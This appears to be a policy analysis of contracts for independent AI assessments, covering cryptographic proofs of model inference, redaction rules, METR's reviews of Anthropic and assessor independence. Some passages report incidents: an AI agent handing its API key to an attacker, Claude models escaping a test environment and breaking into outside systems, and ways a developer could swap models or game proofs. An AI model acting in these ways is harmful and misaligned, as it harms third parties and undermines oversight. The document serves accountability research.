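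| System | Model | Time to produce a proof | Does it hide the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | GPT-2, 81 million parameters | 3,652 seconds on 128 virtual processors | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion | 803 seconds on one GPU | Yes |
| SLP | Llama 2, 70 billion | 1,259 seconds for 5 of the model's 163 blocks | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens on one GPU | Yes |
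| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | About 570 seconds on one GPU | By design, but the security proof is incomplete |

FlashProve still takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model alone, and about 94 times at the heaviest load the team tested. A company could afford that for a test, but not for every answer it sells. If each of the 3,000 questions came to 1,024 tokens with its answer, one GPU could generate all the proofs in just under eight hours. The commitment takes another 39 minutes, once per model. The assessor would need about 14 hours to check the proofs at 17 seconds each, and storing them at 18.78 megabytes each would take about 56 gigabytes.

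Whoever produces the proof needs both the weights and the questions, which is the main drawback for assessors. If Larkfield produces it, Larkfield sees the questions. The proof protects only the developer's secrets, so a test with private questions still needs secure hardware. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) sets out a protocol for proving the result of an auditor's chosen evaluation on a checkpoint the developer has committed to. This would suit an assessor with enough questions to use each one only once.

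A valid proof can also leak secret information. *Sable* (2026), which describes a proof system for a model with about 33 billion weights, acknowledges that its main proof reveals some information about the weights. It also warns that when the weights are secret, the commitment is computed by the party the checker distrusts. A contract should therefore explicitly require a zero-knowledge proof and specify how the assessor will check the commitment.

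Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that FlashProve's paper, formally verified protocol and working code all match. Song, who has built a rival system, objects that FlashProve's proofs cover a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, while companies serve models that use floating-point arithmetic. The two can give different answers on long texts, and an honest company could not then prove the answer it gave.

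FlashProve-Next is meant to fix this by checking random samples of the computation as the company actually ran it. In one trial, it accepted an honest proof and rejected 13 attempts at cheating, including skipped layers and an altered hidden prompt. But with the default settings, a company could skip almost half of the computation in every answer and still pass. Lowering that share to 10% would make a proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

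### Proving that the tested model is the deployed one

A developer has a reason to submit a cautious model for testing and sell a more capable one. Bucknall and colleagues list this as one reason a company might obscure which version it is using. Tang, who set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, contrasts AI with operating systems, where letting outsiders check each component against a published hash is now the norm.

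Proofs suit this problem because the assessor does not have to use its private questions. It can send ordinary prompts through the public product and ask for proofs that the answers came from the model it tested. A small sample is enough. If Larkfield secretly used another model for 5% of its answers, an assessor that demanded proofs for 60 randomly chosen answers would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution. Larkfield must send its answers before it learns which ones the assessor will pick. Proving 60 answers costs very little, whereas proving 1% of all answers with FlashProve would come close to doubling the company's computing bill.

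The floating-point problem makes this hard with today's commercial models. Secure hardware could serve a similar purpose sooner, if the company's public servers attested which weights they were running. Either way, the commitment needs to cover the product's filters, tools and hidden instructions as well as the weights. According to Song, FlashProve-Next covers hidden instructions but FlashProve does not.

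### Assessors as a point of exposure

Developers have some reason to worry about assessors' security. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents, from March and May of that year, that it considered near misses.

In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in a largely AI-written app silently turned off its login check, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for its API key, which the agent gave. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 in credits that a developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because it often runs huge tests that produce odd errors, and because the key had no spending limit. The key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to sensitive data.

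The May incident came closer to exposing a developer's secrets. Attackers who may have wanted access to the most advanced AI models scanned METR's systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords. During the same period, METR accidentally exposed a database through its public transcript viewer. The database was supposed to hold only data from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some outputs from sensitive ones, a category that covers private models and hidden chains of thought. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. METR found no sign that the attackers had found the flaw or seen any private data.

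METR had a recognised security certification and strict internal barriers that limited the damage in March, but the database still contained data that METR's own rules should have kept out. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public systems from its internal ones, and added spending alerts where it could. Two incidents at one organisation are weak evidence of how often assessors leak, especially since other assessors may have had incidents they didn't publish. But they suggest that a drafter should plan for ordinary carelessness as well as for spies. Hurel and colleagues base their recommended controls on established principles such as "assume breach", time-bound access, and giving each person only the access the job requires.

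Poorly isolated tests can also harm people outside the agreement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet from a third party's test environment, or while interacting with one, and then broke into the systems of three organisations. Irregular, an assessor that specialises in cybersecurity, says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that models acted on real systems while treating them as simulations, and promises new protocols to prevent faulty set-ups. A contract should specify who is responsible for isolating the test and who checks the isolation before testing starts.

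### A proved score and a good test

None of these methods shows that a test was worth running. An assessor could ask 3,000 easy questions, or score the answers badly, and still get a correctly signed result. METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol conflicted, and a cryptographic proof of any one of them would not have shown which was right.

Sealing the questions makes this problem worse, because outsiders cannot judge a test they cannot read. A second assessor could review the questions before the test, or the original assessor could publish a random sample of them afterwards and write replacements. Readers can confirm that the published questions came from the original test if the assessor fingerprinted each question separately, adding random text to each so that outsiders cannot check guesses about the unpublished ones.

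### Matching the protection to the secret

How to protect a secret depends mostly on whether the other side needs to read it or only needs an answer computed from it. The secret can stay hidden if an answer is enough, but if people have to read it, a contract can only limit who they are and what they can take away.

| Secret | What the other side needs | Suitable protection |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | To run tests on them | Keep them on the developer's servers or in secure hardware |
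| Training methods and model design | Sometimes to read about them | On-site reading by a few named people, under contract |
| Computing figures | Often only whether they exceed a limit | A remote query that returns yes or no |
| Customer data | Usually only a count | A remote query that returns the count |
| Hazardous findings | To read them, in order to fix the problem | A short list of readers, encrypted storage and delayed publication |
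| Private test questions | To run the model on them | Secure hardware, or using each question once |

Extra protection is worth buying only if it changes the developer's decision or prevents more harm than it costs. Larkfield refused the on-site review because it would have been $3 million worse off, after counting an expected loss of $4 million from a 1% chance of a leak. Cutting that chance to 0.1% would save $3.6 million and leave Larkfield $0.6 million ahead. Larkfield would therefore accept a protection that cost it less than $0.6 million, as long as the assessor could still find as much as before.

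## Settling who controls publication

Secure hardware and remote queries protect secrets while an assessor is working, but the assessor's report can still reveal them. Developers therefore want to read the report before publication, and often to change it. But a developer with the right to remove the description of a training method can also use that right to remove an embarrassing result, and readers may not be able to tell which was removed.

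### Five degrees of control

A contract can give the developer anything from complete control over the report to none:

- With a veto, the developer can stop the report from appearing at all.
- With open-ended redaction, it can remove any non-public information it likes.
- With redaction on named grounds, it can remove only what falls under reasons listed in the contract, such as trade secrets or instructions for causing harm.
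- With a time-limited delay, it can postpone the report for a fixed period, say 90 days, but cannot change it.
- With no prior review, it first sees the report when everyone else does.

Larkfield's on-site review, with the two-week cap on delay to its release, was worth $6 million to it. Suppose that figure assumed redaction on named grounds. Other publication terms would change three of the amounts behind it:

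| Publication terms ($ million) | Trust gained | Expected loss from leaks | Expected cost of adverse findings | Total gain minus total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | 3 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Open-ended redaction | 8 | 4 | 9 | +2 |
| Redaction on named grounds | 12 | 4 | 9 | +6 |
| Delay of up to 90 days | 13 | 16 | 6 | −2 |
| No prior review | 14 | 20 | 9 | −8 |

(The last column also includes the amounts that stay the same, which add up to a gain of 7.)

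Under a veto, Larkfield never suffers bad publicity, but informed readers give the published reports little credit because they know an unfavourable one would not have appeared. A 90-day delay lets Larkfield announce a repair together with the flaw, which also avoids the bad publicity, but its training methods will still be valuable to rivals after the delay ends. With no prior review, Larkfield has to rely on the assessor to recognise what is secret.

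These invented numbers illustrate why a developer might accept limits on its own control. Larkfield does best under named grounds because those limits make the report believable, but only if readers notice the terms. If readers trusted a report under a veto as much as one under named grounds, the veto would be worth 9 to Larkfield, and it would insist on one. Some readers probably would make this mistake, since the laboratory subjects described earlier often trusted silence too much.

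A drafter can offer Larkfield the same 9 without a veto by allowing redaction on named grounds and a short delay in publishing flaws Larkfield has not yet fixed. The AI Evaluator Forum's condition on redaction is close to this.

### What a visible redaction tells the reader

Meta-transparency is an assessor's right to say publicly what access it had, what the developer refused, and whether redactions affected its conclusions. This gives readers some basis for judging those conclusions even when the evidence stays secret.

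Suppose a government adviser reads the summary of an assessment but cannot judge the technical evidence in the body. The adviser knows that the evidence on this kind of question is bad 30% of the time, and that the developer redacts 80% of bad evidence and 20% of good evidence. Out of 100 such assessments, 30 contain bad evidence, and the developer redacts it in 24 of them. The other 70 contain good evidence, and the developer redacts it in 14. So 38 reports carry a redaction, and 24 of those hide bad evidence:

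P(bad | redaction) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%

Of the 62 reports without a redaction, 6 (about 10%) contain bad evidence. If the contract hides redactions, all 100 reports look the same to the adviser, so the adviser's estimate stays at 30%.

The difference affects decisions. An adviser who rejects any product with more than a 50% chance of bad evidence would reject the 38 with visible redactions, which include 24 of the 30 bad products and 14 good ones. If the redactions were hidden, the adviser would approve all 100.

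The inference is weaker when the developer has a legitimate commercial reason to redact good evidence. A rival can often learn as much from a reassuring measurement as from a worrying one. If the developer still redacts 80% of bad evidence, the adviser's estimates depend on how much good evidence it redacts:

| Share of good evidence redacted | Chance of bad evidence, given a redaction | Chance of bad evidence, given no redaction |
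|---|---|---|
| 20% | 63% | 10% |
| 40% | 46% | 13% |
| 60% | 36% | 18% |
| 80% | 30% | 30% |

Once the developer redacts more than about a third of its good evidence, a redaction no longer raises the adviser's probability that the hidden evidence is bad above 50%. If the developer redacts 80% of its good evidence, the adviser can't learn anything from a redaction about whether the evidence is good or bad.

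Making redactions visible also affects what the developer chooses to redact. In the top row, a developer with good evidence looks much worse if it redacts, so it will do so only to protect a valuable secret, which is a small-scale version of unraveling. In the lower rows, the developer has less to lose because everyone already expects it to redact.

A drafter can let the assessor say whether the missing evidence mattered to its conclusions and whether it pointed towards more or less risk. Readers then have to trust the assessor, but they do much less guessing based on the developer's habits.

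### METR's reviews of Anthropic, 2025 to 2026

In August 2025, Anthropic gave a small team at METR a draft report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage their users, along with a version containing the planned redactions. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the scope of the redactions, the reasons for them, whether they were fairly balanced against the public's interest in transparency, and whether any were material to METR's disagreements with the report.

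The redactions were fairly small. They covered details such as how Anthropic filtered its training data and how its models differed from one generation to the next. METR agreed that the details were either open to misuse or commercially sensitive, and thought the balance reasonable. The only redactions that mattered to its assessment concerned how far Opus 4 had advanced on an earlier model and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this information, and readers of the final report could at least learn that METR had received an estimate of the increase in computing power behind Opus 4. Anthropic also marked every redaction where it occurred, which METR valued because readers could then be confident that the rest of the text was intact.

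Anthropic had the right to review METR's own write-up under a non-disclosure agreement, but it made no changes and agreed to link to the write-up. An earlier version of the review had listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had improved its report in the meantime, and METR disclosed both sets of figures. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to its checklist of assumptions, but it revealed that one answer had needed correcting. Anthropic had first described the training pressure on its models' chain of thought as negligible, but on looking again found that it might not have been negligible.

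The following March, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again after reading the unredacted version. In May it was much more critical, concluding that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claims about automated research, partly because the report drew on a staff survey with a weak sample and poorly framed questions. METR had also read five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. METR still published its criticism, which is better evidence of its freedom to publish than favourable reviews are.

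In METR's next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have blocked publication or redacted any part of the text, though it did neither. After hearing Anthropic's comments, they clarified some wording and improved part of their methodology, but changed no conclusions. They called the review relatively lightweight because they had worked only from the internal version of the company's report, and they expected later work to have different terms.

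The absence of redactions in a published review is useful information, but the absence of a veto is not, because the public can only read reviews that the developer did not veto. Suppose assessors carry out 100 reviews, 30 of them adverse, and the developer vetoes 80% of the adverse ones. The public sees 76 reviews, of which 6, or 8%, are adverse. The assessors can truthfully write in each of the 76 that the developer did not veto it. METR's Frontier Risk Report had the same weakness, since companies could withdraw from it silently. If each review were announced before it started, the public would know that 24 were missing.

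### The November 2026 redactions

On 5 November 2026, sixteen days after the review that was subject to a veto, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic had given METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and its researchers' time. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the post, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

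Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and described other important redactions where they arose in the text. This was difficult because describing some redactions clearly would have revealed the removed information.

METR could still publish its main conclusions, including some that were awkward for Anthropic. On the same day, it released a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), about the report Anthropic had issued in August. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the company might already have crossed its own early warning threshold. Readers can therefore be fairly sure that Anthropic was not simply suppressing bad news.

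It is harder to check how strongly the evidence supports those conclusions. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, opened its summary with the finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. According to Brinsa, METR's team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that might have narrowed that range for outsiders. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) read METR as implying that it had a stronger case than it could publish. He noted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow any further acceleration, but accepted the redactions as necessary to get a report at all.

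Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions but acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. The company's reason was that the missing information could speed up other AI developers. That is plausible, and it is partly a safety argument, since a company worried about the pace of AI development should not want to help its rivals go faster.

But this reason applies to good and bad evidence alike. A detailed account of what speeds up research would help a rival whether or not the overall pace was alarming. Anthropic's redactions therefore belong near the bottom of the table above, where a redaction hardly changes the reader's estimate. Readers can see from METR's disclosures how much they are taking on trust, but the redactions alone do not suggest that the hidden evidence is worse than the published conclusions.

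The reason is also very broad. Almost any informative evidence about research speed could help a competitor, so if a contract named this as a ground for redaction, the developer could redact most of what the assessment was about. The contract could instead limit redactions on this ground to material that would save a competent rival a specified amount of work, such as a month of research. Someone other than the developer should then judge whether each redaction meets that test. METR did something similar in 2025, when it publicly judged Anthropic's redactions reasonable. Brinsa reports that in November 2026 METR recorded the company's rationale without endorsing it.

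When Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access in October, it promised less than full disclosure. It said it wanted assessors to understand its systems nearly as well as it did and to share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. In November the public received most of the conclusions but much less of the evidence. The access agreement gives Anthropic no veto over METR's risk analysis, so Anthropic can't block a review, but evidence can still be left out of the published version.

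### OpenAI's terms

Transluce has editorial control over the report on its six-week pilot at OpenAI, but OpenAI sees the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". That wording allows redaction requests on almost any grounds. Transluce can say publicly if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and can escalate disputes about redactions by the same route as disputes about access.

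The other, stricter restriction bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though Transluce will examine at least one of them.

Under Transluce's terms, METR could not have published the evidence from unreleased models in its November assessment. Mowshowitz points out that anyone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace of progress had not changed, apart from a single jump. That argument fails when the unreleased models are included.

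A ban on publishing results about an unreleased model may be tolerable in a short pilot, since those results can reveal a company's plans. The ban would do less harm if it ended when the model was released or after six months, whichever came first. Until then, the assessor could publish one agreed sentence saying whether the withheld findings would change any of its public conclusions.

Transluce's terms handle refused access well. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. A redaction notice covers only evidence the assessor has seen, so without a term like this, a developer could avoid visible redactions by refusing access in the first place. Transluce will also document its working conditions using AEF-1, which should make them easier to compare with those of other assessments.

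Apollo's pilot is an example of the same kind of openness. Long before a four-month assessment could have produced a report, Apollo complained publicly that OpenAI had narrowed its work. Readers of the eventual report will know to ask which parts of training Apollo saw, and OpenAI still has time to widen the access. If Apollo had had to wait until its final report to explain the gap, it would have been too late to fix it.

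Whatever the grounds for redaction, the contract should specify what happens when the developer and the assessor disagree. A developer that can leave a dispute open has something close to a veto. A reasonable rule would give the developer ten working days to mark the passages it wants removed. If a passage is still in dispute on the publication date, the assessor would leave it out, note the omission, and publish everything else.

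### Showing the full report to a few people

A developer that will not publish its evidence may still agree to show it to someone besides the assessor. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted version of Transluce's findings. This stops managers from hiding bad results, including those about internal-only models, from the people who oversee them. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, and the public may not learn what it read or whether it acted.

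A legislature is more independent. In late November 2026, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee responsible for business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. The company's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, gave the same reason as before, but accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

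Byrne (2026) replied the same day under the same title. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that this did not rule out showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence, and he asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne has the stronger argument on this point, because members of Parliament do not train AI models, and the information could accelerate another developer only if it leaked from the committee.

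That risk may still be large enough to matter. Suppose Larkfield showed a secret worth $400 million to 15 members and staff of a committee, and each of them added a 0.1% chance of a leak. Its expected loss would be $6 million, which would cancel its gain from the on-site review. If three named experts read the report in Larkfield's offices instead, the expected loss would be $1.2 million. The committee could appoint those experts and question them afterwards.

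The public benefits only if the readers are allowed to publish their conclusions. Suppose the developer redacts good and bad evidence equally often, so a redaction leaves the government adviser's estimate of the probability that the evidence is bad at 30%. An independent expert then reads the full report, judges correctly nine times out of ten whether the evidence is bad, and publishes only that verdict. The adviser's estimate rises to 79% if the expert calls the evidence bad and falls to about 5% if the expert calls it good. The adviser learns more from this verdict than from visible redactions, even in the most favourable row of the table.

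The assessor's own conclusion already gives the public this kind of verdict. A second reader is most useful to people who doubt the assessor, such as those who think METR is too close to Anthropic. The second reader should therefore have no ties to the assessor or the developer, and neither of them should make the choice of reader on its own.

Legislators can also demand documents. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should want to see the full METR report. If developers expected such demands after every assessment, they might write less down for assessors or show them less. But a legislature can subpoena a company that has never been assessed, so refusing assessment would offer only limited protection.

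Confidential readers are least useful where the science is unsettled. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and companies do not usually make standardised claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Other researchers therefore need to see the evidence so that they can criticise how the assessor interpreted it.

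The November assessment had this problem because researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. A few confidential readers could confirm that METR had described the evidence fairly and still miss the best interpretation.

The contract could require the developer to release each redacted passage after 12 months unless it gave the assessor a specific reason to keep the passage secret. A training metric that would be valuable to a rival today may be worth little in a year, once the rival has made similar progress on its own. The release would come too late for anyone deciding whether to trust the current model, but it would let other researchers check the assessor's reasoning and improve the methods for the next assessment.

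## Paying and selecting assessors without biasing them

When a developer redacts the evidence behind a report, readers have to take much of the report on trust. They have less reason to trust an assessor that the developer chose, pays and can replace, because such an assessor loses business by finding fault. The developer doesn't have to ask for a lenient report, because it can hire someone else next time, and other assessors will notice who gets hired.

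A common safeguard is to ban payment that depends on the findings, as the AI Evaluator Forum's first condition does. But a developer can still consider those findings when deciding whom to hire next. The best evidence on what else might help comes from a trial with pollution auditors in western India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in the state of Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year and sent pollution readings to the factory and the state regulator. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But factories paid about $480 on average for an audit that cost roughly $800 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so some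 auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. They took the 473 factories in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits and randomly put about half of them under new terms for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
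- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Technical staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges never audited these factories themselves.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

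Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories that had stayed on the old terms. Auditors had reported that 93% of those factories met the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat readings. Auditors tended to report figures just below the limit, which presumably attracted less attention than a very clean result.

| | Old terms | New terms |
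|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Particle readings that auditors reported at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new terms therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of terms in the same year reported more pollution under the new ones, so better auditors volunteering for the trial cannot explain the difference.

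About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower among factories under the new terms than in the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The rise was small because mainly the worst polluters cleaned up. They had the most reason to, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

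Duflo and colleagues tested the new terms as a package, so nobody knows how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they introduced it for every auditor in the scheme at once, without a comparison group. They also argue that the parts depend on one another, because a reputation for leniency stays valuable if the factory still chooses the auditor, and an auditor can keep the higher fee and invent the readings if nobody repeats them. They tentatively estimate that the scheme cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of $7,300.

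### What carries over to AI

The finding about firms that worked under both sets of terms is the most useful for AI. It suggests paying less attention to whether an assessor's staff are honest and more to what happens to them after they deliver an unwelcome report.

Random assignment is harder to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, while the AI Evaluator Forum has twelve members, only some of which study any given risk. If three assessors are qualified to test for scheming, a random draw still picks the developer's favourite a third of the time, and all three know they will work with the same few developers again. AI assessors also need weeks to learn a developer's systems, so a new draw every year would waste much of what they learned. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of longer than a year where auditors need this kind of start-up time.

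The repeat readings worked because auditors and colleges measured the same pollutants with the same equipment. Few measurements of AI are as well established. Competent assessors' findings could differ as widely as METR's own estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol did, and a bonus for accuracy would then pay assessors for agreeing with each other. A second assessor can still recheck questions that have a right answer, such as whether the tests ran as described or whether the transcripts quoted in a report are typical of the rest.

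Gujarat's factories also had less choice than AI developers have. A factory that submitted no audit risked being closed and losing its water and electricity, although about 30% submitted none in a given year, some because they said the rules did not cover them. An AI developer that dislikes its assigned assessor can decline the audit unless a law requires it. The factories that cut their pollution were the ones the regulator was likely to punish, so honest reports about AI may change little if no customer, board or government acts on them.

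### Credit ratings before 2008

One advantage of a market with few assessors might be that each has a valuable reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that concern for reputation can improve audits even when firms hire their own auditors, but they cite recent American history as a warning against relying on it.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, a handful of agencies rated most bonds, and the company issuing a bond usually paid for its rating. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of the resulting bias. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations (bundles of loans sold to investors in slices). The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with the business side, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors.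 The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

In 2008, New York's attorney general and the rating agencies agreed to require issuers to pay for ratings upfront, so that an agency would keep its fee even if the issuer disliked the rating. The issuer could still take its next bond to another agency, however, so an unfavorable rating still put future fees at risk.

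### Rewards other than a fee

Assessors differ in which funding they accept. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones. According to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally asks its clients for fair market value. It refuses pay that depends on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* permits donations from developers' employees. In 2025, Anthropic employees provided 32% of Transluce's revenue and OpenAI employees 6%, all as unrestricted gifts. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves.

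A market fee has some advantages. The Gujarat audits were worthless partly because they were too cheap, and readers can easily see a fee. A donor who works at Anthropic may want nothing in return, but could gain or lose from a verdict on Anthropic or on its rival OpenAI, where Transluce is starting its pilot. Transluce discloses these donations, gives funders no editorial control and bars staff from evaluating a developer in which they have a significant financial interest. These safeguards don't help much if the organisation would have to lay people off when donors lost interest.

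Refusing all of this money, as METR does, still leaves other rewards:

- *Future access.* A developer can decline to invite an assessor back. METR has already admitted to picking its battles over redactions for this reason.
- *Free computing.* METR uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers. The theft in March showed how much such credits can be worth.
- *Future jobs.* Developers hire people with exactly the skills assessors have, and can pay them far more.
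- *Shared donors.* People who made money from AI companies also fund charities that support assessors.
- *Social ties.* METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself if the legal standard for accountants applied.

One of Anthropic's criteria for assessors is independence, which means they should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part better than most assessors. Operational independence is harder because no assessor can examine Anthropic's internal models unless Anthropic gives them access.

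### How independent METR is

METR's finances are its strongest defence. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced a philanthropic grant of about $17 million. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* announced further commitments of around $71 million, raised in about six months. Even spread over several years, that would let METR operate without the goodwill of any single developer. METR has also published criticism of Anthropic's reasoning, as in its May review.

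Not everyone finds this funding reassuring. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced the connections between AI companies, their investors, charities linked to effective altruism and the Forum's members. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund assessors, and staff move between the companies, charities and assessors. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell, with a charity as the intermediary between them and the inspectors.

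The comparison is fair as a test of public trust, and METR's own conflict policy uses a similar test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have materially less trust in the assessment. But a chain of donations is weak evidence that anyone softened a finding, and some of the donors METR lists, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, are general philanthropies. Gyges identified the more serious weakness, which is that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority. A donor who wanted a gentler report would have to influence METR indirectly, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access, and more donations would not restore it.

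### The dispute over AEF-1's conflict rules

People involved with the Forum responded to that first post by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman then wrote the second post, on 3 December, in response, accusing the standard of missing conflicts that scientific journals routinely catch. The Forum does not appear to have replied publicly by 5 December.

One complaint is that AEF-1's question about employment is too narrow. It asks whether staff working on an evaluation "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor, so someone who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman reports that METR's November assessment of Anthropic included an evaluator who was discussing a job with the company, and that METR still recorded "No". METR disclosed the talks itself, but someone who read only the checklist would have missed them.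 Another METR researcher, credited on the Frontier Risk Report, had recently left OpenAI, which the report covered.

Another gap in AEF-1 is that it does not expressly bar a developer's rival from controlling the assessor, though it does bar the developer under evaluation from doing so. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI and took an investment from Anthropic in 2025. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. Bak-Coleman also argues that the standard is weak on conflicts of interest involving family and friends, cannot address pressure from the prospect of future access, and lets an assessor's donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

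AEF-1 partly addresses this. It tells assessors to disclose relevant conflicts in general and to publish their own conflict policy, and a conscientious assessor would report a job offer under either rule. But Bak-Coleman is right that specific questions are safer, because the assessors who most need the rule are the least likely to volunteer the information.

Most of these problems are easy to fix. The journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant, and AEF-1 could cover the same period, along with pending offers and current job talks. American heart associations let an expert with ties to a competing company join the discussion of a guideline but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. An AI assessor could similarly let former employees of the developer, who often know best where to look, help with the investigation while other people decide on the conclusions.

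A graded score might also work better than a yes-or-no checklist for judging assessors' qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that the EU's AI Office is developing such a score, and that experts from 19 organisations discussed a draft in July 2026. The office should score qualifications and independence separately, or an assessor could offset a serious conflict of interest with strong technical skills.

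### Who chooses, who pays and who can dismiss

Conflict rules manage the pressure on an assessor. Changing who holds power over it would reduce the pressure itself.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hiring | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Philanthropy | The developer, if the assessor agrees | Donors | The developer, by ending access; donors, by not renewing |
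| Pooled industry fund | The fund | Developers jointly | The fund; a developer, by leaving it |
| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers, through a fee | The clearinghouse; a developer, by opting out |
| Government institute | The government | Taxpayers | The government; the developer, if access is voluntary |
| Several assessors, under any of these | As above | As above | As above, but dismissing one leaves the others |

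Koivula and Tlaie (2025) proposed the pooled fund in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate would be about $10 million to $50 million for each of the largest companies. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period with one company. They cite Enron as a warning, because its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from it in consulting fees and overlooked signs of fraud. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to start the fund, so the nonprofit would need a board that developers could not replace.

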